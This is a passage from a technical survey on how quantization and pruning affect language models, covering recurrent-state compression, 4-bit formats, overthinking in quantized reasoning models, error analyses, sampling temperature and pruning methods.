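That other part was the recurrent state. Qwen3.8 and several other recent models replace most of their ordinary attention layers with linear attention. Each linear attention layer keeps a fixed-size table of numbers, the recurrent state, instead of a growing KV cache, and updates it at every token. A server that handles many users at once has to hold a separate state for each, which is a reason to compress it.

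Weights need rounding only once, but a compressed state needs it again after every token. Yao and colleagues write the accumulated error as

$$E_t = A_t E_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is the new rounding error and $A_t$ determines how much of the old error survives the update. If a layer retains 99.9% of its state at each token, half of an error is still there almost 700 tokens later.

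With simple rounding of the state and 16-bit weights, Qwen3.8-27B lost far more on long answers than on short ones:

| Bits in the recurrent state | Average on seven long reasoning tests (%) | Average on six short tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 80.6 | 87.8 |
| 8 | 71.9 | 86.3 |
| 6 | 45.0 | 82.5 |
| 4 | 12.7 | 65.7 |

An operator who tested an 8-bit state only on short questions would see a loss of 1.5 points and miss a loss of 8.7 points. *ReplaySSM* (2026) also found that the loss from a 4-bit state grows with the length of the output. On a 120B Nemotron model from Nvidia, 20.7% of answers reached the token limit, up from 5.7%.

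Better rounding removes most of the damage. STEPQuant gives more bits to the parts of the state that hold information longest and fits separate scales to the rows and columns. At about 4.6 bits, it scored 80.5% on the long tests, almost the same as with the 32-bit state. It worked less well on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, whose score fell from 70.2% to 54.1% at the same nominal setting. SGLang, the serving software in these experiments, keeps the state at 32 bits by default, so the problem arises only if an operator compresses it.

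### Four-bit floating-point formats

Recent Nvidia processors can calculate directly in MXFP4 and NVFP4. When Liu and colleagues used plain conversion to MXFP4 for weights, activations and cache, the 32B distilled Qwen lost 12.2 points of accuracy and the 70B Llama lost 31.3. One reason for these losses is that MXFP4 uses larger groups than NVFP4. Another, explained in *Search Your Block Floating Point Scales!* (2026), is that it allows only powers of two as scales. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) reports that better scaling narrowed the average accuracy gap between the two formats from 10% to under 1%.

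Large models lose little accuracy under NVFP4. In *Replay the Curvature* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.5-397B kept 99.35% of its original score over 15,461 questions, and Llama-3.3-70B scored 100.84% of its original. Answers were capped at 8,192 tokens, so the tests exclude the longest reasoning. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, found that NVFP4 lowered scores by 0.6 points for its 375B model and 1.1 for its 32B model, with almost no loss at FP8. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) also found little change at FP8, with an average of +0.06 points over 32 benchmarks. Scores rose on 17 of them and fell on 15.

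Small models lose more accuracy here too. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the NVFP4 version of Llama-3.1-8B lost 3.8 points on GSM8K but only 1.3 on MMLU.

### Models trained for low precision

Training can recover much of the accuracy lost to rounding, but the fair baseline is a 16-bit model given the same amount of extra training. *ReQAT* (2026) started from the 14B distilled Qwen, which scores about 56% on AIME-120. Converting its weights directly to MXFP4 reduced this to 50.4%. Ordinary quantization-aware training on 350 million tokens raised it to 62.3%, and the ReQAT method raised it to 68.0%. The same amount of extra training raised the 16-bit version to 64.8%, so the gains over the original model do not show that low precision improves reasoning. Ordinary quantization-aware training still fell 2.5 points short of the 16-bit baseline.

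For its Nemotron 3.5 models, Nvidia used quantization-aware distillation, which trains the low-precision model to reproduce the predictions of the 16-bit original. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the released NVFP4 version kept a median of 99.5% of the original's score across 35 benchmarks. Switching from an 8-bit to a 4-bit cache lowered the median only to 99.4%. The median can stay high even if scores on a few tests fall sharply. Outsiders cannot make the same comparison for gpt-oss because OpenAI released the models only with 4-bit expert weights.

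### Agents and long contexts

*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding models on 115 competition problems, running each version three times. The models had a Python tool, so they could run their code and had a chance to notice mistakes. Neither AWQ nor GPTQ at 4 bits caused a statistically significant loss of accuracy. The largest drop, from 13.9% to 10.7% in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B under AWQ, narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051 with each problem treated as one unit). That drop is almost a quarter of the model's original accuracy, so the lack of a significant result doesn't rule out a substantial loss. AWQ also changed how the 7B model solved problems. Solutions found without the tool fell from 17 to none, while solutions found with it rose from 10 to 25.

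Jang and colleagues found a firmer null result for the final scores of customer-service agents. At 4 bits, scores did not change significantly in any of the ten combinations of model and task. In seven of them, equivalence tests, which check whether a difference is reliably smaller than a chosen limit, ruled out a change of more than 7.5 points. Simply repeating a run of 456 conversations moved the average by about 1.5 points, so a real loss of 3 or 4 points could still have gone undetected.

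With STEPQuant at either 6 or 4 bits, Qwen3.8-27B still found every planted fact in inputs of 128,000 tokens. This is much easier than reasoning over a long document, though, and it does not test how well the model writes a long text. *K2-Horizon* also warns that tests on short inputs do not cover the full length a model accepts.

### Losses by precision, model size and task length

The next table sets some of these results side by side. Long answers typically run to thousands of tokens.

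| Precision | Model | Test | Answers | Change in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (FP8) | Indic model, about 32B | 32 benchmarks | Mixed | +0.06 | *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* |
| 8-bit weights, activations and cache | Distilled Qwen, 32B | Five reasoning tests | Long | +0.05 | Liu and colleagues |
| 4-bit weights | Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | Short | −15.4 | Lee and colleagues |
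| 4-bit weights | Llama-3.1-405B | GSM8K | Short | 0.0 | Lee and colleagues |
| 4-bit weights | Qwen3-4B | MMLU-Pro | Long | −2.8 | Liang and colleagues |
| 4-bit weights | Qwen3.8-27B | Seven reasoning tests | Long | −1.3 | Yao and colleagues |
| 4-bit weights | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Competition programming | Several turns | −3.2, not significant | Mehboob and colleagues |
| 4-bit (NVFP4) | K2-Horizon, 375B | Developer's benchmarks | Mixed | −0.6 | *K2-Horizon* |
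| 3-bit weights | Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | Five reasoning tests | Long | −16.6 | Liu and colleagues |
| 3-bit weights | Distilled Qwen, 32B | Five reasoning tests | Long | −3.2 | Liu and colleagues |
| Nominal 2-bit file | Qwen3.8-27B | IFBench | Long | No visible change | Migdał |
| Nominal 1-bit file | Qwen3.8-27B | GPQA Diamond | Long | Down to chance | Migdał |
| 8-bit recurrent state | Qwen3.8-27B | Six language tests | Short | −1.5 | Yao and colleagues |
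| 8-bit recurrent state | Qwen3.8-27B | Seven reasoning tests | Long | −8.7 | Yao and colleagues |

Rows from different studies are only roughly comparable, because the tests and the rounding methods differ.

### Sample sizes, prompts and calibration text

Running the original and compressed models on the same questions reliably detects large losses, but small ones are harder to detect. Liu and colleagues' AIME-120 scores are consistent with one answer per problem, since each corresponds to a whole number of problems correct, and the models chose their tokens partly at random. If 15% of the problems flip between right and wrong from one run to the next, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. A loss of five problems, or 4.2 points, could then easily occur by chance. A pass rate on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench has a standard error of 4 to 5 points,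 so Migdał's matching scores rule out a collapse but not a modest decline.

Sampling more answers per question reduces this noise, but 30 AIME problems still don't represent mathematics as a whole. Small tests also can't rank similar compression methods. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares four NVFP4 recipes. The recipe whose predictions stayed closest to the original model's had the lowest GPQA Diamond score, at 89.3%, while the others scored up to 91.0%.

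For agents, prompt wording can matter more than precision. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) compared 8-bit and 4-bit versions of two small models on twenty tasks in which a tool temporarily fails. For Qwen2.5-7B, the result ranged across five prompts from a 50-point advantage for the 4-bit version to a 35-point advantage for the 8-bit version, so an experiment with only one prompt could have found either version better.

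The choice of calibration text can also inflate test scores. Liu and colleagues calibrated GPTQ on mathematical reasoning that the models had written themselves, which resembles three of their five tests. When they used Wikipedia text instead for the 1.5B model at 3 bits, its average score fell from 38.1% to 28.3%. AWQ was less sensitive, scoring 34.6% with the mathematical text and 32.8% with Wikipedia. Someone who downloads a 3-bit GPTQ model calibrated on general text may therefore get noticeably worse results than the published scores suggest.

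## What goes wrong inside the reasoning of quantized models

Test scores measure how often a quantized model gives a wrong answer, but not how it reached that answer. Several groups have therefore examined the model's reasoning, usually by having other language models read it. Sometimes the quantized model makes a wrong step and builds on it, and sometimes it finds the right answer but then reasons its way to a wrong one.

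### Right answers found and then abandoned

The most detailed account of abandoned answers is *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, by researchers at Meta. They compressed the distilled Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights in several ways and ran each version on the 500 problems of MATH-500. The last column of the table counts the wrong answers the model gave after reaching the correct solution.

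| Version | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens of reasoning | Wrong answers | Right answer abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 85.6 | 5,156 | 72 | 19 |
| 3-bit weights (GPTQ) | 71.6 | 6,813 | 142 | 39 |
| 4-bit weights, activations and cache (FlatQuant) | 66.4 | 8,041 | 168 | 64 |
| 3-bit weights (AWQ) | 47.0 | 23,444 | 265 | 139 |

One problem was to find the largest eight-digit number in base 2 and write it in base 10. The original model answered 255 after 1,124 tokens. The 3-bit AWQ version also worked out 255, but then it considered other possible meanings of "eight-digit", tried reading the digits in base 10, and went on for 5,494 tokens without giving a final answer.

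The researchers call this failure overthinking. They labeled some wrong answers by hand, adjusted GPT-5's instructions until it agreed with the human labels more than 95% of the time, and had it label the rest. The other labels were wrong plan, calculation mistake, and formatting or other faults. Overthinking accounts for 120 of the 193 errors that 3-bit AWQ added. The remaining 73 show that the model also became worse at finding answers in the first place. In some of the 120, the model may have mentioned the right number only by luck, since a chain of thought four times as long has more chances to include it.

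### Why the two models diverge at words such as "Wait"

To find out which words lead the model into errors, the researchers measured the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the original model and its 3-bit AWQ version. At every position, they gave both models the same problem and the same partial solution, because if each model had written its own, differences in the earlier text would have contributed to differences in later predictions. They then averaged the divergence for each token that the quantized model had chosen, leaving out tokens that occurred fewer than 50 times.

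The averages were highest for words such as "Wait", "But", "Alternatively" and "maybe", and lowest for digits, mathematical symbols and formatting marks. Decision margins explain the pattern. They are wide after "128 + 64 =" but narrow after a finished calculation, when a model may be almost equally likely to conclude, check its work or try another approach. The divergence at a position closely followed the original model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible tokens (rank correlation 0.92). At the most uncertain fifth of positions, words of hesitation were two to four times as likely to be among the top 20 candidates as they were elsewhere.

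This explains why rounding affects "Wait" more than "64", but not why the quantized model writes "Wait" more often, since noise could just as easily remove the word. One possible reason is that an extra "Wait" starts a new line of reasoning in which the model may write "Wait" again, while removing one only lets the model finish. The Meta researchers describe their own account as an intuition about one kind of failure, not a complete causal explanation.

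### Testing the diagnosis with a penalty

If these words cause the extra reasoning, making them rarer should shorten it. The researchers listed 50 of them, including "perhaps" and "reconsider", and subtracted a fixed penalty from their logits at every step. A penalty of 1 divides a word's odds by about 2.7. Across six compressed versions of the 1.5B model and five tests, penalties from 0.5 to 4 shortened the reasoning by 12 to 23% on average and left accuracy the same or slightly higher. With 3-bit AWQ on MATH-500, the best penalty reduced abandoned answers from 139 to 58 and total errors from 265 to 194.

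Penalizing 50 random tokens had almost no effect. Penalizing the 50 tokens with the lowest divergence, mostly digits and symbols, made the reasoning up to 41% longer and less accurate. Making the hesitation words more likely, rather than less likely, made the reasoning up to 445% longer and sharply reduced accuracy.

These controls leave little doubt that such words govern the length of the reasoning, but they are weaker evidence that the words account for the damage from quantization. Even with the penalty, the 3-bit model scored 61.2% on MATH-500, 24 points below the original. The penalty also helped uncompressed models. The 16-bit 7B Qwen gained an average of 3.2 points over the five tests, while its 3-bit AWQ version gained 0.2. All these gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried eight penalty strengths for each version and reported the one with the best accuracy.

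### Milder effects in larger models

Larger models again generally lost less accuracy, and their reasoning also grew much less. The next table gives changes from the 16-bit original, averaged over the five tests.

| Model | Accuracy, 3-bit AWQ (points) | Length, 3-bit AWQ | Accuracy, 3-bit GPTQ (points) | Length, 3-bit GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | −19.5 | +149% | −10.7 | +34% |
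| Distilled Qwen, 7B | −6.2 | +23% | −7.5 | +22% |
| Distilled Llama, 8B | −14.5 | +5% | −11.6 | +33% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | −4.0 | +14% | −5.3 | −3% |
| QwQ-32B | −6.1 | +6% | −6.4 | +3% |

Across all 28 compressed versions, larger losses tended to go with longer reasoning (a rank correlation of −0.73 between the changes in accuracy and length). But there were exceptions. Under AWQ, the 8B Llama lost 14.5 points while writing only 5% more. On the AIME problems, its accuracy fell from 44.4% to 12.2%, while its average length rose only from 14,533 to 14,787 tokens. The researchers counted abandoned answers only for the 1.5B model, so it is unclear how far overthinking explains the losses in the others.

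### Locating the first faulty step

All five of those models reason at length and can revise their answers. Li and colleagues, whose 4-bit model left out the 27th of February, instead studied ordinary chat models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, which they had trained to write short numbered solutions. For each problem that the 16-bit model solved and the quantized one did not, they looked for the first wrong step in the quantized model's solution.

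DeepSeek-R1 labeled the step and type of error in each failure, and the researchers accepted its label if at least three of four other language models agreed. Two people decided the remaining cases, and the researchers audited 2% of the accepted ones by hand. They report that the automatic labels matched the final human judgment in 97.2% of 9,908 failures.

In one failure, a 4-bit Llama-3.1-8B had to find the value of $c$ for which the circle $x^2-10x+y^2+6y+c=0$ has a radius of 1. It completed both squares correctly and reached

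$$(x-5)^2+(y+3)^2-34+c=0$$

It then set $-34+c$ equal to 1, when the squared radius is $34-c$, and answered 35 instead of 33.

Li and colleagues sorted such errors into four types. Conceptual errors misunderstand the problem or overlook a condition, method errors misapply a procedure or formula, execution errors are slips in arithmetic or algebra, and reasoning errors are steps that do not follow from the ones before. Pooling their counts for seven models gives these shares, with AWQ and GPTQ combined in the second column:

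| Type of first error | All wrong answers at 16 bits | New wrong answers at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 61% | 62% |
| Method | 12% | 16% |
| Execution | 12% | 20% |
| Reasoning | 12% | 1% |

They conclude that quantization mainly harms procedure and calculation, yet more than 60% of the new failures still began with a conceptual error. The shares of method and execution errors did rise, but the columns cover different problems. The second includes only problems that the 16-bit models could solve, where a slip may be more likely to cause failure than a misunderstanding. Reasoning errors appear to vanish because each solution is labeled only by its first error, and reasoning errors usually come later.

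These types of error are hard to tell apart. When a model mishandled the upper limit of the inequality $1/4 < x/7 < 1/3$, one judge labeled the mistake an execution error, two labeled it a method error, and two labeled it a conceptual error.

### Repairing the first faulty step

Li and colleagues then tried to repair the models. They cut each failed solution at its first faulty step and had a larger model finish it correctly from there. They then trained the 4-bit model to prefer the corrected version using direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of one text relative to another. Training needed as few as 332 examples and three to five minutes on one graphics processor. The AWQ version of Qwen2.5-3B improved from 29.0% to 38.4% on MATH-500, close to the 16-bit model's 39.0%. The 0.5B version improved only from 8.2% to 9.4%, compared with 16.6% at 16 bits, and its GSM8K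 score fell slightly.

Finding the faulty step explains only part of the improvement. Training on solutions restarted at that step raised the average score on GSM8K, MATH-500 and MMLU from 53.3% to 57.4% across four 4-bit versions of two 3B models. Training on an equal number of randomly chosen math solutions raised it to 55.7%, so more than half of the gain came from extra math training. With full correct solutions to the failed problems, not restarted at the faulty step, the average fell to 51.8%.

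### Where the two diagnoses agree and conflict

Both groups trace the damage to individual decisions that affect everything the model writes afterward, and both recovered part of the loss by changing those decisions. They disagree about which decisions matter. Li and colleagues emphasize procedure and arithmetic, whereas the Meta researchers found that the original and quantized models agree most closely on digits and symbols.

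The difference between the models may explain much of this. A chat model writes a short list of steps and seldom goes back, so a wrong sign stays in the solution. A reasoning model has room to catch the wrong sign, but also to discard a correct result. The labels also differ, since Li and colleagues have no category for an abandoned answer. A low average divergence on digits does not rule out arithmetic damage, because the average can stay low even when a few digits change.

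Neither group applied its labels to the other's kind of model, so this reconciliation is untested. Both used language models as judges and labeled errors only in models with 8 billion weights or fewer. A judge can fairly easily check whether a text contains the correct answer, but classifying the mistake in a wrong step is much more a matter of opinion. The count of abandoned answers is therefore the more trustworthy of the two results.

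### Longer reasoning at unchanged accuracy

Reasoning can also grow longer without any loss of accuracy. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, define an inflation ratio, where $L$ is the average number of reasoning tokens:

$$\frac{L_{\text{quantized}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{original}}}$$

Quantizing Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, to 3 bits with GPTQ made its reasoning 19% longer but barely changed its average accuracy on six reasoning tests (74.7%, against 74.8% for the original). At 4 bits, the better methods lengthened the reasoning of this model and the smaller Qwen3-4B by 4 to 14%, while plain rounding lengthened it by about 43%. 3-bit AWQ lengthened the 4B model's reasoning by 276%, but also lowered its accuracy by 27 points. Most of the tests had only 100 questions, so a loss of a few points could go undetected even where accuracy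 appeared unchanged.

Some of the additional text was repetition. Lian and colleagues looked for steps that nearly duplicated others, using an embedding model, which converts text into numbers that reflect its meaning. On simple programming problems, most of the 3-bit solutions had more steps than the originals, and many had a larger share of near-duplicates.

Longer reasoning can cancel out the speed gained from quantization. The 4-bit format produced tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast, yet Qwen3-4B took 292 seconds to finish one test at 4 bits and 285 seconds at 16. Telling the 4-bit model not to restate itself cut its reasoning by 30% on the programming problems, but accuracy fell from 90% to 81%, so some of that text was useful. Calibrating the 3-bit GPTQ version on mathematical reasoning instead of Wikipedia text worked better, raising average accuracy from 28% to 65% and shortening the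 reasoning from 30,000 tokens to 12,000. Quantization-aware training did better still, reaching 68% with 9,500 tokens, compared with 73% and 8,500 for the original model.

### Temperature and endless repetition

Some of the longest reasoning is a loop that runs until the software cuts it off, and how often this happens depends on the temperature. The software divides the logits by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a lower temperature shifts probability toward the most likely tokens. In *TempQuant*, Athmaram, Ma and Rao (2026) found that 3-bit Qwen3-4B at a temperature of 0.6 spread its probabilities about as widely as the 16-bit original did at 0.74. Random noise of the same size did not have this effect. A wider spread gives more probability to less likely tokens, which may be another reason why words such as "Wait" become more common.

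It would seem natural to correct this by lowering the temperature, but that made the 3-bit model much worse:

| Temperature | 16-bit accuracy on MATH (%) | 3-bit accuracy on MATH (%) | 3-bit responses cut off at the length limit, four tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95.1 | 15.2 | 97.6 |
| 0.6 | 95.8 | 29.9 | 83.7 |
| 1.0 | 95.1 | 50.4 | 48.6 |

At most positions, rounding spreads out the probabilities but doesn't change which token is most likely. At a few, it makes a different token the most likely, and these positions account for most of the KL divergence from the original model. Sampling at a low temperature almost always picks the wrong token there, while a higher temperature makes the original model's choice more likely.

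TempQuant searches for the temperature and top-p (a cutoff that removes unlikely tokens) that bring the quantized model's probabilities closest to the original's. It needs a few hundred sample responses but not the correct answers. When a user requests a temperature of 0.6, it samples the 3-bit model at 1.01 with no cutoff, which raised MATH accuracy from 29.9% to 52.4%. A second version, which uses a small network to choose the settings for each token, was no more accurate at a requested 0.6 and took 18 to 34% longer per token.

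The remedy mainly stops loops. It raised the MATH score of a 3-bit Gemma 4 31B from 70% to 90%, but it did not help the distilled 8B Llama, which rarely repeats itself. It only partly reduced overthinking. For Qwen3-4B, more than 40 points of the loss remained, so much of the problem lay outside the sampling settings. Lian and colleagues always took the most likely token, which is the limiting case of a low temperature, so their largest inflation ratios may overstate the effect at ordinary settings.

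### Changes in the language of the reasoning

Quantization can also change the language a model reasons in. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, Shafique and Marchisio (2026) gave models math problems in eight languages and told them to reason in the language of the question. The 16-bit distilled 7B Qwen did so on 88.9% of the Russian problems. After 4-bit quantization with AutoRound, which learns whether to round each weight up or down, the share fell to 63.5%, while accuracy rose from 37.6% to 40.2%.

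Quantization can also make a model reason more often in the language of the problem. GPTQ raised the share of Chinese problems that OLMo-3-7B-Think reasoned through in Chinese from 11.3% to 44.2%, and accuracy fell from 54.0% to 49.3%. Most other shifts in reasoning language were smaller than 8 points, and there was hardly any change on English problems.

Accuracy may hold because the model switches to a language it reasons better in. The uncompressed Qwen did this when problems became harder. From the easiest level of Bengali problems to the next, the share of its reasoning in Bengali fell from 97.9% to 1.6%, yet accuracy rose slightly. Problem difficulty can therefore change the language of reasoning far more than quantization does.

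### What a user can notice

The worst of these failures are noticeable. A model that writes four times as much and gets half its answers wrong fails any routine accuracy test, and a user will notice if an answer never arrives. A Russian speaker who can read the reasoning will also notice if it switches to another language.

Milder damage is harder to recognize because uncompressed reasoning models also write "Wait" and abandon right answers, as the original 1.5B model did in 26% of its errors. Someone reading a single chain of thought can't tell whether the original model would have stopped sooner. The short solutions Li and colleagues studied, like the one about February, contain no hesitation.

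The length of a model's reasoning also doesn't always reveal a loss of accuracy, as the 8B Llama's AIME results show. When Lian and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on calling software tools over several turns, the 3-bit and 4-bit versions both used about 7,450 tokens of reasoning, but the 3-bit version scored 31% and the 4-bit version scored 51%. The test capped the reasoning at each step, which may have hidden some of the difference in length.

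Some services show only the final answer, so the user can't see hesitation or a change of language in the reasoning, and longer reasoning appears only as a delay. Lian and colleagues simulated this delay on a server handling 64 requests at once by setting the reasoning length directly. When they made the reasoning 10% longer, the 90th-percentile wait for the first visible word rose from 1,050 to 1,400 seconds. A busy server causes the same kind of delay, so the user can't tell from the wait alone that the model has changed.

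## Experiments on pruned models

Sparsity is the share of a model's weights that pruning removes, usually by setting them to zero. For the same memory reduction, pruning harms reasoning more than quantization does, and the harm often doesn't show up in perplexity. Pruning's effect on refusals is less clear, because pruned models stop refusing some requests and start refusing others.

### How pruning methods choose what to remove

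Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. It ignores the inputs those weights multiply, so it may delete a small weight that carries a strong signal. Wanda, a method from 2023, takes the inputs into account. Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, give its score for the weight that connects input $j$ to output $i$:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \times \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

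Here $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ measures the overall size of input $j$ on a calibration text. For each output, Wanda removes the weights with the lowest scores.

Suppose an output has two weights, 0.5 and 0.1, whose inputs have sizes 0.2 and 3. Magnitude pruning removes the 0.1 weight because it is smaller. Wanda multiplies each weight by the size of its input, which gives scores of 0.1 and 0.3, so it removes the 0.5 weight, which contributes less to the output. Choices like this may explain why Wanda did so much less harm than magnitude pruning in Almeida Felicio's example from Gemma-3-4B.

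SparseGPT also adjusts the weights that it keeps. It prunes one layer at a time, choosing sparse weights $\widehat{W}$ that keep $\lVert WX - \widehat{W}X \rVert^2$ small, which is the squared difference between the layer's original and new outputs on the calibration text. If two inputs are always equal and their weights are 0.3 and 0.5, SparseGPT can delete the 0.3 and raise the 0.5 to 0.8 without changing the output. Real inputs are only partly correlated, so the correction is incomplete.

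All three methods can leave zeros scattered through the model, which ordinary hardware can't easily skip. Recent Nvidia processors can run faster if the zeros follow the 2:4 pattern, with exactly two zeros in each group of four consecutive weights. This pattern restricts which weights can be removed, because each group has to lose two even if all four matter.

Removing whole layers speeds up a model on any hardware. One common rule, Block Influence, removes the layers whose outputs are most similar to their inputs, and another removes layers from the end. In a mixture-of-experts model, developers can also remove whole experts, such as those that receive few tokens.

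### Damage that perplexity misses

Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Compressing LLMs*, were among the first to show how much perplexity can miss. They pruned Vicuna, a family of early open chatbots, and found no significant change in perplexity up to about 45 to 60% sparsity. But the pruned models stayed within 5% of the original's accuracy on trivia questions only up to 20 or 25% sparsity, and accuracy fell sharply after that. It fell by half or more with 2:4 and similar sparsity patterns. The wrong answers were still fluent and coherent.

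Much of this loss was in recalling facts. When the prompt included documents containing the answer, the 13B model stayed within 5% of the original model's performance up to about 50% sparsity. Pruned models also wrote good summaries, so an operator who tested one only on summarizing could miss its loss of knowledge.

*Beyond Perplexity* (2024) reports a similar pattern for TÜLU-2-13B, an open chat model. As sparsity increased from 10% to 50% with SparseGPT, the share of informative answers stayed near 98%, while the share of truthful answers fell from 52.0% to 38.9%. Truthfulness rose again at 60% sparsity.

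Arithmetic can also get worse while perplexity hardly changes. Hasan and colleagues used Wanda to remove 30% of the weights in the attention layers of Llama-2-7B-chat. Perplexity rose by less than 5%, from 6.94 to 7.26, and MMLU fell by 1.3 points. But the GSM8K score fell from 19.7% to 15.5%, a relative drop of more than a fifth.

Multiple-choice tests can miss damage because they supply the right answer as an option. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B with Wanda and asked it the same questions in open and multiple-choice form. Of the questions that the original model had answered correctly in both forms, the pruned model answered 12% in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali correctly only when it saw the options.

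In these cases, the first token of the right answer had typically slipped from first place to third or fourth. Across all the questions, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 37.8% when the model always chose its top token, but the share of questions with at least one right answer in ten random samples only fell from 57.0% to 56.3%. Pruning therefore seems to reverse close decisions much as rounding does. Some of the failures are mild. For example, the original model answered "Around 1427" when asked when the Azores were discovered, and the pruned model answered "the 15th century", which is less precise but which the researchers counted as wrong.

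### Reasoning at different sparsity levels

In *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025) pruned two of DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models with SparseGPT. They tested the models on 30 AIME problems, 203 logical deductions from FOLIO, 250 questions about when a person was free (Temporal Sequences), and 100 questions from MuSiQue, which require a model to recall several facts and combine them. The table shows the 70B Llama's accuracy in percent.

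| Weights removed | AIME 2024 | FOLIO | Temporal Sequences | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 78.8 | 100.0 | 13.0 |
| 30% | 63.3 | 79.3 | 99.6 | 14.0 |
| 40% | 56.7 | 73.9 | 98.8 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 26.7 | 70.9 | 97.2 | 6.0 |
| 60% | 0.0 | 65.0 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 49.8 | 15.6 | 0.0 |

The 50% version lost 2.8 points on Temporal Sequences and 36.6 points on AIME, so testing it only on Temporal Sequences would miss the larger loss. The 32B Qwen's AIME score fell similarly, from 66.7% to 30.0% at 50% sparsity and to zero at 60%. These results come from single runs, but averages over three runs at 50% sparsity show equally large losses. At 70 or 80% sparsity, the damage becomes visible in the output, because the Qwen model sometimes repeats one sentence until it reaches the length limit.

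Zhang and colleagues conclude that pruning harms knowledge more than reasoning, because the Llama's MuSiQue score fell from 13 correct answers to 6 at 40% sparsity, before its AIME score collapsed. However, MuSiQue also requires reasoning. *UniComp* (2026), a comparison of compression methods, found the opposite for Llama-3.1-8B, which kept 84% of its original performance on knowledge tests but only 40% on reasoning tests after pruning with Wanda. Which ability suffers more seems to depend on the model and on how the tests measure knowledge.

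### Calibrating on the model's own reasoning

Pruning methods usually calibrate on ordinary web text, but a reasoning model mostly processes text it has generated itself. In *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025) therefore had each original model solve math problems, then calibrated SparseGPT on the problems and the model's reasoning. The table compares the two kinds of calibration at 50% sparsity.

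| Model | Test | Original (%) | Calibrated on web text (%) | Calibrated on own reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | MATH-500 | 83.2 | 35.6 | 66.4 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | MATH-500 | 93.6 | 74.4 | 90.0 |
| Distilled Llama, 70B | MATH-500 | 95.4 | 81.8 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 63.3 | 3.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | AIME 2025 | 66.7 | 30.0 | 60.0 |

Part of the gain comes simply from calibrating on mathematics. When calibrated on only the problem statements, the 7B Qwen scored 81.2%, about halfway between the two other results. At 20 or 30% sparsity, the choice of calibration text made little difference except in the smallest models.

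Pruning can also make a reasoning model slower, because the pruned model writes more. The original 7B Qwen finished MATH-500 in 23 minutes. The pruned version calibrated on web text took 135 minutes, and the one calibrated on reasoning took 35.

Milder damage can be hard to notice on easy problems. *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long–Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026) describes a pruned model that lost 1.9 points on GSM8K, 3.1 on MATH-500 and 14.0 on AIME. Its reasoning on GSM8K grew from 386 to 799 tokens, mostly in answers that ended normally.

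### Failure to stop

Pruned models lose some accuracy because they run out of tokens before giving an answer. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (*To Reason but Not to Stop*, 2026) tested pruned versions of the 7B Qwen on the harder MATH-500 problems that the unpruned model had solved. As sparsity increased from 50% to 60%, the share of responses that ran out of tokens rose from 3.8% to 16.8%, while the share that ended with a wrong answer rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%.

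At 60% sparsity, 41% of the unfinished responses already contained the right answer, typically about an eighth of the way through. Quadrupling the token limit recovered at most three more responses in any setting, because the models were usually repeating themselves.

To test whether pruning had destroyed the model's ability to stop reasoning, Nguyen and colleagues fed the original model's reasoning to pruned versions. At the point where the original had stopped, the version with 60% sparsity gave the end-of-reasoning marker a probability of 0.92. It could still stop at a suitable point, but its own reasoning seldom reached one. At 70% sparsity, the probability fell to 0.04. This failure to stop resembles the overthinking in quantized models.

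### Pruning and quantization at equal memory

At 50% sparsity, the remaining 16-bit weights take up an average of 8 bits per original weight, and marking which weights remain adds about 1 bit. A half-pruned model is therefore about twice the size of a 4-bit one. Even so, it usually reasons less well. Zhang and colleagues' averages over AIME, FOLIO and Temporal Sequences show the difference:

| Version | Approximate bits per original weight | Distilled Llama, 70B (%) | Distilled Qwen, 32B (%) |
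|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 81.8 | 82.2 |
| 4-bit weights (AWQ) | 4 | 80.4 | 83.1 |
| 3-bit weights (GPTQ) | 3 | 72.6 | 72.5 |
| Half the weights removed (SparseGPT) | 9 | 64.2 | 66.2 |

To match the 4-bit files in size, pruning alone would have to remove at least three quarters of the weights, and both models already scored zero on AIME at 60% sparsity. Better calibration would narrow the gap at 50% sparsity but is unlikely to close it at equal memory. The survey *Efficient Reasoning Models* (2025) cites a study by Srivastava and colleagues, which also found that pruning harmed small language models significantly and quantization harmed them little.

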